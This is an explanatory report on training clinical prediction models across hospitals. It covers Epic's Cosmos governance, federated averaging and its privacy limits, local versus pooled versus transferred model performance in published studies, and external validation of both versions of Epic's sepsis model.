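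The published results also do not show how well Curiosity would work at a new hospital. The researchers held out a tenth of the patients for testing but no whole hospitals, so the model had learned from other patients at the same hospitals. Nagarathnam and colleagues say the model still needs prospective studies, local validation and calibration before routine clinical use.

Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) had asked for tests of this kind of model on fundamentally different groups of patients, without retraining. It also warned that if 60 of 100 simulated futures include a readmission, the patient's real risk is not necessarily 60%. Nigam Shah co-wrote both that article and *Curiosity-0826-4B*, which checks the calibration of predicted deaths but does not test the model at hospitals left out of training.

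### Who controls Cosmos

A common objection to collections like Cosmos is that they give one company too much control and prevent outsiders from checking its models. Epic's *Cosmos License Agreement* (2025), in its version for a North Carolina health system, supports much of this. A contributing health system grants Epic and the other users a "perpetual and irrevocable license" to its data. If it leaves, it loses access to Cosmos, but the data it has already sent normally stay. For access, consultants and other third parties need a recommendation from the Cosmos governing council, the agreement of most members, and Epic's consent. Changes to the rules need a majority of the council and Epic's approval.

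The rules also forbid users from trying to work out which organisation a record came from. A guide for Yale researchers, *Yale New Haven Health System (YNHHS) Epic*, explains that in the de-identified data, dates are shifted and the locations and sources of records are hidden. An independent statistician therefore could not easily leave out one hospital at a time, or test whether a model does worse at small rural hospitals.

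Epic has a reasonable answer to privacy concerns. Epic's *Cosmos Governance* describes an elected council of 15 members from the contributing organisations, a ban on selling the data, and audits of everything users do. In *Comet*, Epic promises to evaluate Curiosity separately for each use before it enters daily work. Researchers at contributing organisations have had access to the models since February 2026, so people outside Epic can test them.

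However, these researchers work at organisations whose patients are likely to be in the training data, and testing the model on those patients would make it look better than it is. They could use patients who arrived after April 16, 2025, when the training data end, but this would test the model at a later time, not at a new hospital. The new hospital would have to be one that never contributed to Cosmos, and such a hospital normally has no access. Epic and the council could solve this by letting an independent body run the model at hospitals outside Cosmos without showing that body anyone's records.

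*Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by HHS, proposes different rules for a public collection. Hospitals would keep ownership of their data and agree on how long it stays in the collection. Low-risk data would be open to all, while users of more sensitive data would sign an agreement. The governing committee would include patients and publish its decisions. No such central repository exists yet.

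### Federated averaging

Hospitals can also keep their own records and send only the results of calculations, which avoids a central collection. Research networks already do this for simpler questions. Members of PCORnet, a US network, store their records in a shared format and run programs that researchers send them. PCORnet's *Interactive Population Insights*, for example, describes the patients its members treated in 2025. Running a program once at each site is enough for counts and averages, but training a model takes many steps, each of which depends on the last.

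*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, a 2016 paper, introduced the standard method, called federated averaging. It works as follows:

1. A central server sends the same starting model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a while.
3. Each hospital sends its new parameters back to the server.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to hospitals with more records.
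5. The server sends the averaged model to every hospital, and the process repeats.

The average in step 4 is

w = Σ (n_k/n) · w_k

Here w_k is the set of parameters from hospital k, n_k is that hospital's number of records, and n is the total number of records across hospitals. Burkhart and colleagues used this method with 122,251 intensive care stays from three health systems. Suppose a given parameter has the values in the last column after one round.

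| Health system | Stays | Weight | Parameter after local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | 22,000 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Northwestern Medicine | 65,756 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston (MIMIC) | 34,495 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The new shared value is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.54 × 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.40 = 0.364, which is closer to Northwestern's value than the simple average of 0.40 is.

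If each hospital calculated only one small correction from all its records before averaging, the result would match one step of training on the pooled records. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) notes that this approach needs very many rounds, so in federated averaging each hospital makes many corrections between rounds. This makes the hospitals' copies of the model drift apart. If each hospital went through its records once in batches of 100, Chicago's copy would change 220 times and Northwestern's about 658 times before the server averaged them.

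Burkhart and colleagues found that a few rounds of averaging were enough. The average AUROC was 0.767 when the server averaged the models once, 0.779 after five rounds, and 0.781 after 10 or 50. Their model had about 77 million parameters, or roughly 300 megabytes at four bytes each. Each hospital would therefore send about 3 gigabytes over ten rounds, a small amount for a modern network.

Weighting by size disadvantages small hospitals. If a rural hospital with 500 stays joined these three health systems, its weight would be 0.4%, so its patients would have almost no effect on the shared model. Burkhart and colleagues suggest giving more weight to hospitals that resemble the one that will use the model, or adapting the shared model at each hospital afterwards.

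### What parameters can reveal

Federated training keeps records inside each hospital, but the parameters can still reveal information about patients. The simplest case is a logistic regression that a hospital updates using one patient. The change in each parameter is proportional to (y − p)·x, where y is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 otherwise, p is the predicted risk, and x is the value of that parameter's input. The intercept has no input, so its change is proportional to (y − p) alone. Anyone who sees both changes can divide the parameter's change by the intercept's to get x. If the intercept changed by 0.02 and the parameter for heart rate by 2.4, the patient's heart rate was 120.

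Updates based on thousands of patients mix their values together, which makes it much harder to infer any one patient's data. Rare inputs remain a risk. If only one patient at a hospital took a certain drug, only that patient's record would raise or lower the drug's parameter, and the direction of the change would suggest whether the patient had the outcome.

Hospitals have two main defences. They can add random numbers to their parameters that cancel out in the server's sum, so the server can recover only the total. This does not help if there are only two hospitals, because each can subtract its own contribution from the total to get the other's. They can also limit each patient's influence and add random noise that does not cancel out. This noise makes the model less accurate, especially for rare outcomes and small hospitals, which are the main reasons for training together.

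The finished model can also reveal information, whether hospitals pooled their records or used federated training. Removing identifiers before training reduces the harm if a model reproduces part of a record. Epic (2026) says that Curiosity contains no identifiable personal information.

### What each hospital still has to do

Federated training still requires hospitals to record facts in the same way. In Burkhart and colleagues' experiment, specialists had already translated all three sets of records into CLIF. The team then used the Boston records to build its list of events and set the cut-offs that divide each laboratory result into ten levels, and applied both to the other two health systems. Every hospital in a federation has to accept such choices before training begins.

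Errors are also harder to find when nobody can see all the records. In the antibiotic project described earlier, Stanford's data made it look as if more than half of its patients had just taken an antibiotic. A team with all the data in one place can compare hospitals and notice a discrepancy like this. In a federation, each hospital has to find its own errors or share enough summary statistics for others to spot them.

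Each hospital also needs computers that can train the model, engineers to run the software, and an agreement on who owns the result. There is little research so far on how difficult this is in practice. Burkhart and colleagues had all three sets of records in one place so that they could compare federated with pooled training, and they note that most published studies of federated learning in health care are simulations at a single institution. A small hospital without the staff to take part could still use the finished model, but the model would not have been trained on its patients' records.

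## What comparisons of local, pooled and federated training found

Advocates of local and multi-hospital training disagree about which model performs better at the hospital that will use it, and researchers can measure this. Some studies add other hospitals' records to the hospital's own, as happens when a hospital joins a pool. Others test a model built entirely elsewhere, which is what a hospital usually gets when it buys a finished product. The two kinds of study have produced considerably different results.

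### Three health systems and 122,251 stays

In August 2026 Burkhart and colleagues compared all the main options on the same 122,251 intensive care stays at the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict 12 later outcomes, including death, mechanical ventilation, low blood pressure and severe anaemia. The team kept a fifth of the stays at each health system for testing. At Chicago and Northwestern these were the most recent stays, so the test resembled real use.

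The team trained a generative model to predict the next event in a patient's record. For each outcome, a small logistic regression then estimated the risk from the model's summary of the first day. The team also trained two conventional models directly on each outcome, a logistic regression and LightGBM, which builds gradient-boosted trees. The table shows the average AUROC across outcomes and health systems.

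| Model | Trained where it was tested | Trained at one other system | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.776 |
| LightGBM | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.795 |
| Generative model | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.816 |

Pooling raised the generative model's AUROC by 0.006, which means the pooled model would correctly rank about six more of every 1,000 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. That gain is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.013 around most of the individual AUROCs. Pooling raised LightGBM's AUROC by 0.002 on average but lowered it slightly at Chicago and Boston. Switching from a local LightGBM to a local generative model would have raised a health system's AUROC by 0.017, almost three times the generative model's gain from pooling. However, the two local models were about equal on a summary of PPV across thresholds.

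Moving a model to another health system reduced performance by much more than pooling improved it. The loss was 0.025 for the generative model and 0.079 for LightGBM. The paper does not make clear whether the small regressions for a transferred generative model used records from the old health system or the new one. If they used the new system's records, the generative model had some local training that LightGBM lacked, which biases the comparison in its favor.

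The team tested federated training on a version of the generative model that went through the data only once. Its average AUROC was 0.787 with local training, 0.800 with pooling and 0.781 with ten rounds of federated averaging. Federated averaging came close to pooling but did slightly worse than local training. Combining the hospitals' updates with FedAdam, which adjusts the size of each update automatically, gave an AUROC 0.13 to 0.17 below pooling, far worse than local training.

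### Adding other hospitals' records to a hospital's own

The gain from pooling depends partly on how the model represents the records. In *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026) used almost 300,000 intensive care stays from seven public datasets, four American and one each from the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. They predicted death, long stays, kidney injury and laboratory results from the first 12 hours of each stay.

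They prepared the records in two ways. The conventional way was to map each collection to the same 48 variables. The other was to turn every entry into text and have a language model translate the Dutch and German into English, which avoided mapping the inputs by hand.

With the 48 variables, pooling lowered the average AUROC from 0.780 to 0.774, with a drop in all seven collections. With text, pooling raised the best method's average from 0.776 to 0.788, with a gain in all seven. The researchers suggest that a model can learn less from other hospitals when it is given a short list of shared variables than when it is given full records. The best pooled model's AUROC was still only 0.008 higher than the best local model's, similar to the gain Burkhart and colleagues found. The pooled model also had some local tuning, because the team saved the version that did best on each collection's validation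 patients.

Size does not explain which collections gained most. With the best text method, Stanford's collection, the smallest at 6,739 stays, gained 0.005, while Northwestern's, with 42,137 stays, gained 0.016.

Which hospitals join the pool may matter more. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths at 12 of the eICU hospitals, using 1,500 training stays from each. They trained a classifier to predict which of two hospitals a patient came from, and treated the hospitals as similar if it could hardly distinguish their patients.

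At one hospital, a logistic regression trained on local records had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, even though this quadrupled the training data. Using a mixture of records from all the hospitals made no difference. These are small differences for a test on 400 patients, of whom perhaps 20 to 40 died. The similarity score was only a rough guide to how well one hospital's model would work at another (a correlation of −0.30), but differences in age, race and death rates were no better as guides.

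Hospitals that already had plenty of data often gained nothing from pooling. Barak-Corren and colleagues predicted admission for 288,962 visits to the emergency departments of two children's hospitals, in Boston and Los Angeles, and South Shore, a general hospital near Boston. Each had more than 75,000 visits. Local and pooled models had the same AUROC at each hospital, 0.90 at the Boston children's hospital and 0.93 at the other two. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) combined the records of two large Dutch teaching hospitals and also found no difference between pooled and local models at either.

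Pooling may have made predictions worse at one Los Angeles hospital. In *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues (2024) predicted which patients would do well on a slow form of dialysis for the severely ill. A model trained at UCLA had an AUROC of 0.835 there. A model trained on records from both UCLA and Cedars-Sinai, another Los Angeles hospital, had an AUROC of 0.770 at UCLA and 0.796 at Cedars-Sinai. The size of the loss at UCLA is uncertain because the two UCLA figures come from different test patients and the combined model could use only the inputs that both hospitals recorded. The combined model's overall AUROC of 0.848 is higher partly because the test also included patients who had never received the treatment.

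### Using a model trained elsewhere

A hospital that buys a model has usually not contributed data to its training. The table below compares models trained at the test hospital with models from other hospitals that predict the same outcome.

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) used 334,812 intensive care stays from Amsterdam, Bern, Boston and the eICU hospitals. They trained neural networks on three of these sources and tested them on the fourth. In *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index*, Patel, Trujillo-Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested a model built on a large multi-hospital database of children's records at a hospital outside that database, Children's National in Washington. The model predicts whether a child will be in intensive care or on an ordinary ward 6 to 30 hours later.

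| Outcome | Test hospital | AUROC, trained there | AUROC, trained elsewhere | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | A large eICU hospital | 0.796 | 0.849 | Johnson and colleagues |
| Death in intensive care | Bern | 0.84 | 0.79 | Rockenschaub and colleagues |
| Kidney injury within 6 hours | Bern | 0.83 | 0.68 | Rockenschaub and colleagues |
| Readmission or death within 7 days of leaving intensive care | Amsterdam | 0.765 | 0.711 | Dam and colleagues |
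| Admission from the emergency department | South Shore | 0.93 | 0.65 to 0.74 | Barak-Corren and colleagues |
| Intensive care or ward 6 to 30 hours later | Children's National | 0.91 to 0.94 | 0.49 to 0.55 | Patel and colleagues |

The type of outcome explains much of this pattern. Death has the same meaning everywhere, and the signs that precede it, such as falling blood pressure, are similar across hospitals. But staff decide whether to admit patients or place them in intensive care, and those decisions depend on available beds and nurses and on local rules. Children's National requires intensive care for every child under three who needs continuous medication to open the airways, and for every patient who needs hourly neurological checks. Other hospitals treat some of these children on ordinary wards.

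These rules probably do not account for the whole failure at Children's National. Very sick children go to intensive care at every hospital, yet the outside model did no better than guessing there, after reaching about 0.95 on the multi-hospital data. An error in matching the hospital's medications or laboratory tests to the model's inputs could have had the same effect, and the published results do not rule it out. Patel and colleagues rebuilt the model locally with the same variables and methods, which fixed the problem whatever its cause. The rebuilt model's high AUROC comes largely from children who stayed where they were. Only 124 of about 3,000 test patients moved from a ward to intensive care, and at a threshold that caught 95% of all intensive care cases, the model correctly predicted 73% to 81% of those moves.

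Models that predict kidney injury also transferred badly, even though it is a biological outcome. In the records that Rockenschaub and colleagues used, 19% of patients in Amsterdam and 23% in Bern developed kidney injury, compared with 38% and 42% in the two American sources. Some of that gap may reflect how often staff measure urine and creatinine, which doctors use to diagnose kidney injury.

In the Dutch readmission study, one group of patients caused most of the performance loss when a model was used at a new hospital. The model came from two teaching hospitals, one of which does no heart surgery. At the academic hospital in Amsterdam, its AUROC was only 0.014 lower than the local model's for heart surgery patients and 0.015 lower for everyone else, but 0.054 lower across all patients. The outside model underestimated the difference in risk between the two groups. It predicted an average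 risk of 6.8% for heart surgery patients, but only 2.2% of them returned to intensive care or died. For other patients, its average of 9.3% was almost exactly right.

Ordinary recalibration, which applies one formula to every patient, would not fix this. The hospital would need a separate correction for heart surgery patients.

Models do not always transfer well between similar hospitals either. The emergency model from the Boston children's hospital had an AUROC of 0.85 at the Los Angeles children's hospital but 0.74 at South Shore, where most patients are adults. The Los Angeles model, however, reached only 0.62 at the Boston hospital. Performance can also drop between nearby hospitals. When Zamanzadeh and colleagues moved the UCLA dialysis model across the city to Cedars-Sinai, its AUROC fell from 0.835 to 0.633. The team had to fill in inputs that Cedars-Sinai did not record, and patients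 there had fewer laboratory tests.

Transport loss can also vary between models from the same hospital. In the antibiotic project, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues first trained models on Stanford's records alone. The largest fall they show for urine infections was for vancomycin, from 0.838 at Stanford to 0.738 at East Carolina. They then trained models on pooled records from all four centres, but could not measure how much this helped because they tested the Stanford and pooled models on different patients.

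### Training on more hospitals

A model trained on many hospitals should transfer better than one trained on two or three. Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, separate the causes of error for a model that predicts a number, such as length of stay, at a new hospital:

average squared error = error in the model's estimated parameters + variation between hospitals + variation between patients

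In one simulation, the variation between hospitals was 4 and the variation between patients was 1, so the error could not fall below about 5 without information about the new hospital. With 200 training patients, the error was 5.90 when they came from five hospitals and 5.21 when they came from 40. Spreading the same number of patients over more hospitals therefore removed more than three quarters of the error above that minimum.

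Of the remaining 5, 4 comes from the new hospital's own difference from the average, which can be estimated from a few local patients but not from outside records. If the rest of the model were correct, averaging its errors for 20 local patients would reduce the 4 to about 0.05. Yes-or-no outcomes need far more patients because each one provides less information. For both kinds of outcome, data from other hospitals can be used to estimate the effects of age or blood pressure, and local data to estimate the hospital's overall level.

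Experiments on real records gave partly similar results. In the Rockenschaub study, a model trained on one source lost as much as 0.21 at another. A model trained on three sources usually did about as well at the fourth as the best single-source model, except sometimes for kidney injury. The researchers think a larger pool is more likely to include a hospital similar to the new one. This would protect a hospital that cannot tell in advance which outside model suits it. But the pooled models often overestimated risk, so they still needed recalibration.

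Special training methods are not yet a substitute for data from more hospitals. The same team tried five algorithms designed to find patterns that hold across sites, and none was consistently better than simply pooling the data. One raised the AUROC for kidney injury in Bern from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it at the other three sources. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tried one of the five on their antibiotic data, and it also did no better than pooling.

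### How many local patients it takes

The advantage of an outside model shrinks as a hospital accumulates its own records. Burkhart and colleagues trained local models on samples of different sizes from each of three health systems and compared them with a federated model trained on the other two. The federated model generally performed better when the local samples were smallest. Local models became competitive after about 3,000 stays, although the exact point varied between health systems and performance measures.

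The figure of 3,000 is an average over 12 outcomes that differ greatly in frequency. Among 3,000 patients, about 840 would start mechanical ventilation after the first day, but only about six would develop dangerously low sodium. A hospital that wants to predict a rare outcome should therefore check how many cases of it are in its data, as well as how many stays.

In 2018, Johnson and colleagues found that a model trained on 2,400 of a hospital's own patients still had a lower AUROC than one trained at other hospitals. They trained a logistic regression on half of their 46 eICU hospitals and tested it at the largest of the others, where they also trained a local model. As they added local patients, 200 at a time, the local model's AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.796. The outside model's stayed at 0.849 because the team only recalibrated it. They expected the local model to keep improving with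 more data.

The choice of hospital may explain much of this result. Shen and colleagues, using a slightly different selection of eICU stays, report that only 1.9% of patients at the same hospital died. At that rate, 2,400 patients would include about 46 deaths, and the local regression had 82 inputs. Johnson and colleagues also counted deaths after intensive care, so they probably had more, but still few for so many inputs. Shen and colleagues found that this hospital could do better with another hospital's records than with its own, by up to 0.06.

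The outside model's good result at one hospital did not guarantee good results at others. Its AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 across the hospitals that Johnson and colleagues left out of training. For every 100 deaths it predicted, 56 patients died at some of these hospitals and 143 at others.

### Adapting a shared model with local records

A hospital can also start with a shared model and adjust it. Barak-Corren and colleagues tested a version of this in the emergency department study, choosing the inputs at one hospital and re-estimating the model at another on local records. The AUROC was 0.87 to 0.92, against 0.90 to 0.93 for fully local models and 0.62 to 0.85 for the outside model used unchanged. They call the method calibration, but they refitted the model on each hospital's full set of records. This approach saves the work of choosing inputs and mapping hundreds of others, but it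 does not reduce the number of patients needed.

Fine-tuning, in which a large neural network already trained elsewhere continues training on local records, can reduce the number of local patients needed. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) describes an intensive care network fine-tuned on several outside collections. With 30% of the local data, it beat networks trained from scratch on all the local data, except on eICU, where local data were plentiful. The choice of comparison favours fine-tuning, because a small hospital would otherwise use simpler models, which need much less data than large networks.

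*Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) reports a similar advantage for predicting death with up to 10,000 local training examples. Refitting only the network's last layer worked about as well as refitting the whole network, and would take less computation. But the strongest result came from a network trained partly on MIMIC-IV and tested on MIMIC-III, an earlier collection from the same Boston hospital covering some of the same years, so it provides little evidence about performance at a new hospital.

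Two studies that moved models into or out of Stanford got opposite results. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) tested how well a model trained elsewhere predicted new diagnoses at Stanford. Given only a handful of local patients with and without each diagnosis, it beat a model of similar size trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients. More than 20% of the medical codes did not match at first, and the team aligned them before the test. *FoMoH* (2025) moved a model trained at Stanford to Columbia University's medical centre in New York and fitted only a simple final step on local records. The transferred model did worse than the same type of model trained at Columbia, and worse than an ordinary model built for each task.

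Differences in recording could explain the failure at Columbia. Its patients had an average of 118 different recorded events a year, compared with 29 at Stanford, so the model was applied to much denser records than those it was trained on. Burkhart and colleagues found a much smaller loss of performance between hospitals, but they compared only intensive care patients, and specialists had already converted those patients' records into one format.

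Fine-tuning seems to save time more than it improves final performance. When Hur and colleagues fine-tuned models on all of a new hospital's records, the models performed about as well as those trained only on that hospital's records. Burkhart and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which a Stanford model quickly matched the best local performance in Boston and at a Toronto children's hospital once it continued training on their records.

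Some corrections need no patient records. For the antibiotic models, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues shifted every prediction by the difference between the local resistance rate and the rate in the training data, which is the same correction as changing a in recalibration. At centres left out of training where the two rates differed by at least three percentage points, this reduced the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 6.1 to 3.7 points. The test used the true rate for the patients being predicted. A hospital would have to use last year's rate, so its improvement would probably be smaller.

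### Which hospitals should train locally

A large health system should usually train on its own records. The experiments suggest that once it has several thousand relevant stays and a few hundred cases of the outcome, pooling would add at most about 0.01 to its model's AUROC, and sometimes nothing. That gain is small compared with the legal work and data mapping that pooling requires. The system may gain more by keeping its model up to date. In 21 comparisons by Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, models tested on later patients had an AUROC about 0.04 lower than models tested on patients from the same period as the training data.

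A new or small hospital should start with a shared model, as Burkhart and colleagues advise, preferably one trained on many similar hospitals, and recalibrate it. The evidence for this is indirect, because Burkhart and colleagues and Johnson and colleagues simulated small hospitals by taking small samples from large ones. A rural hospital also has different patients, fewer specialists and fewer tests, so a shared model might lose more performance there than these experiments suggest. Most of the other studies also used academic or large teaching hospitals. All of them used past records, and none measured whether patients did better.

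For outcomes that depend on local decisions, such as admission or transfer to intensive care, even a small hospital should be wary of an outside model. The emergency department results suggest using the outside model's inputs but estimating the parameters on local data. If the hospital has too few patients for that, none of these studies gives good reason to expect useful predictions.

A hospital with enough records should train a simple local model before it buys a model, because a model can keep its AUROC at a new hospital and still do worse than one trained there. Rockenschaub and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model trained on eICU, which had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 at the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC. It appeared to have transferred without loss, but a model trained on the Boston hospital's own records reached 0.824.

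## The Epic sepsis model before and after local training

Epic's sepsis model shows what local training does for a commercial product. Hospitals across the United States first used a version with fixed parameters. A second version has been available since 2022, and Epic recommends that each hospital train it on its own records. Several teams have tested one or both versions.

### Version 1 and the Michigan study

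Epic trained version 1 of its sepsis model, a logistic regression, on about 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems. Its inputs included antibiotic orders. Every hospital received the same parameters and chose only the alert threshold. More than half of US hospitals and health systems already used Epic's record software, so the model was easy to turn on, and hundreds of hospitals did. Healthcare Innovation reported in 2021 that Epic had told customers the model was highly accurate, although no independent group had validated it.

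In June 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts for 6,971 patients, and only 12% of them had sepsis. It missed 1,709 cases, two thirds of the total.

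An alert is most useful when staff have not yet acted. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics by three hours after onset, and missed about 680 others whose antibiotics were also late or never given. It flagged about a fifth of such patients, and they made up about 1 in 38 of all the patients for whom it raised alerts.

Epic disputed the study. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team but not ward doctors and nurses. Epic also said that the researchers had left out the tuning hospitals must do before using the model, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

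A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, as Epic said, but it would also have missed even more cases, and the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The threshold does not affect the AUROC, so it cannot explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

The Michigan researchers traced that gap to the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), Epic had counted patients whose bills listed sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. In his view, Epic's model predicts when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and they miss some cases. A 2023 study that Dutta and colleagues cite supports this explanation. It identified sepsis by diagnosis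 codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, the top of Epic's range.

### Why results varied between hospitals

The definition was only one reason for the different results. Patrick Lyons and colleagues tested version 1 on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. The model may therefore be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less ill.

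This pattern limits what local training can achieve. Local training can correct the weight a model gives to a fever or low blood pressure at a particular hospital, but it cannot separate patients with sepsis from other very sick patients whose recorded data are similar.

Other Epic models have also done worse in outside tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled studies of five Epic models, including those for sepsis, readmission and deterioration. The AUROCs in outside tests were lower than those Epic reported and varied widely.

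### Predictions made before treatment

Version 1 could also appear accurate by detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs of treatment.

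| Predictions counted | AUROC | PPV | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The second row excludes predictions made after onset, but in 85% of the sepsis cases, the first sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. From then on, version 1's predictions could reflect the doctors' orders.

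Part of the drop occurs because less information is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that reliance on clinicians' orders probably explains less than half of Epic's loss.

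Evidence on whether the alerts helped patients is mixed. In a randomised trial that MetroHealth in Cleveland reported in 2021, emergency department patients received antibiotics sooner when both clinicians and pharmacists saw the warnings. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in antibiotic timing. Alerting pharmacists may speed up drug delivery even if the doctor already suspects sepsis, so a weak model could still help in some hospitals.

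Epic also pointed to a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. By 2026 Dutta and colleagues knew of only one published study suggesting that the model improved patients' outcomes. That study compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced alerts. They warn that it identified sepsis by billing codes, and that staff who are watching for sepsis record more mild cases. The death rate among recorded cases can then fall even if the alerts don't prevent any deaths.

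### What Epic changed in 2022

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model to customers in August 2022. STAT (2022), a health news outlet, obtained documents in which Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before using it. Lyons told STAT that this was "likely to increase accuracy at a lot of different places".

At the same time, Epic also replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, and the billing-based definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders.

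In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, an Epic spokesperson said that work on the revision had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and that Sepsis-3 did not exist when Epic developed its first model.

Hospitals have been slow to switch to version 2. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

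### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, starting when each system put it into use. All four had first trained the model on their own patients. To compare the systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the cases they counted as sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth |
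|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Median hours from alert to sepsis | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The AUROCs are far better than the 0.63 from 2021, but they still vary by 0.10 after local training. The two lowest come from systems whose data covered only large specialist hospitals, where more sepsis develops after admission in patients who are already very ill. The pattern was similar in the nine-hospital study of version 1.

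Excluding some sepsis cases makes version 2 look more sensitive than it is. In the first hour of a visit, the model cannot give reliable scores without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, so it gave useful warning in at most 42% of Michigan's cases. The equivalent figure at Emory is 54%. Drawing blood sooner might solve this problem, but training on local records cannot.

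The long warning times at Oregon should also be interpreted cautiously. The model's first alert came more than 81 hours before sepsis for a quarter of the patients it correctly flagged there. An alert that early may reflect a different problem, and staff would probably have dismissed it long before the infection developed.

Version 2 relies less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROCs fell by just 0.01 to 0.03.

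### Counting patients and counting predictions

The PPVs in the table above are patient-level, with each hospital stay counted once. Wong and colleagues also calculated prediction-level PPVs, with every score counted. These depend on the time horizon, the period after a score within which sepsis must occur.

Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold ten hours before sepsis begins and stays above it. At one score every 15 minutes, that is 40 high scores. A second patient never develops sepsis but stays above the threshold for two days, which produces 192 high scores.

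| Method | Correct | False | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-level | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Prediction-level, 4-hour horizon | 16 | 216 | 7% |
| Prediction-level, 12-hour horizon | 40 | 192 | 17% |

With a four-hour horizon, the first 24 high scores of the patient who did develop sepsis also count as false, because they came too early. The patient-level figure suits a hospital that wants to put patients on a watch list once, and the prediction-level figure suits one whose staff respond to every high score.

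The same effect appeared at all four health systems. To find one case, staff would have to respond to 24 to 69 high scores with a four-hour horizon, 21 to 35 with a 12-hour horizon, and 4 to 8 when the horizon was the rest of the stay. Michigan had the highest four-hour figure, partly because its patients stayed longer. The median patient there had 93 scores, compared with 11 at MetroHealth, so each long stay without sepsis added many chances for a false alert.

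Hospitals usually silence repeat alerts to protect staff. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeats for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the PPV low. Tuttle and colleagues tested the same rule at the three Tufts hospitals around Boston, and the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false alert that silenced a useful later one.

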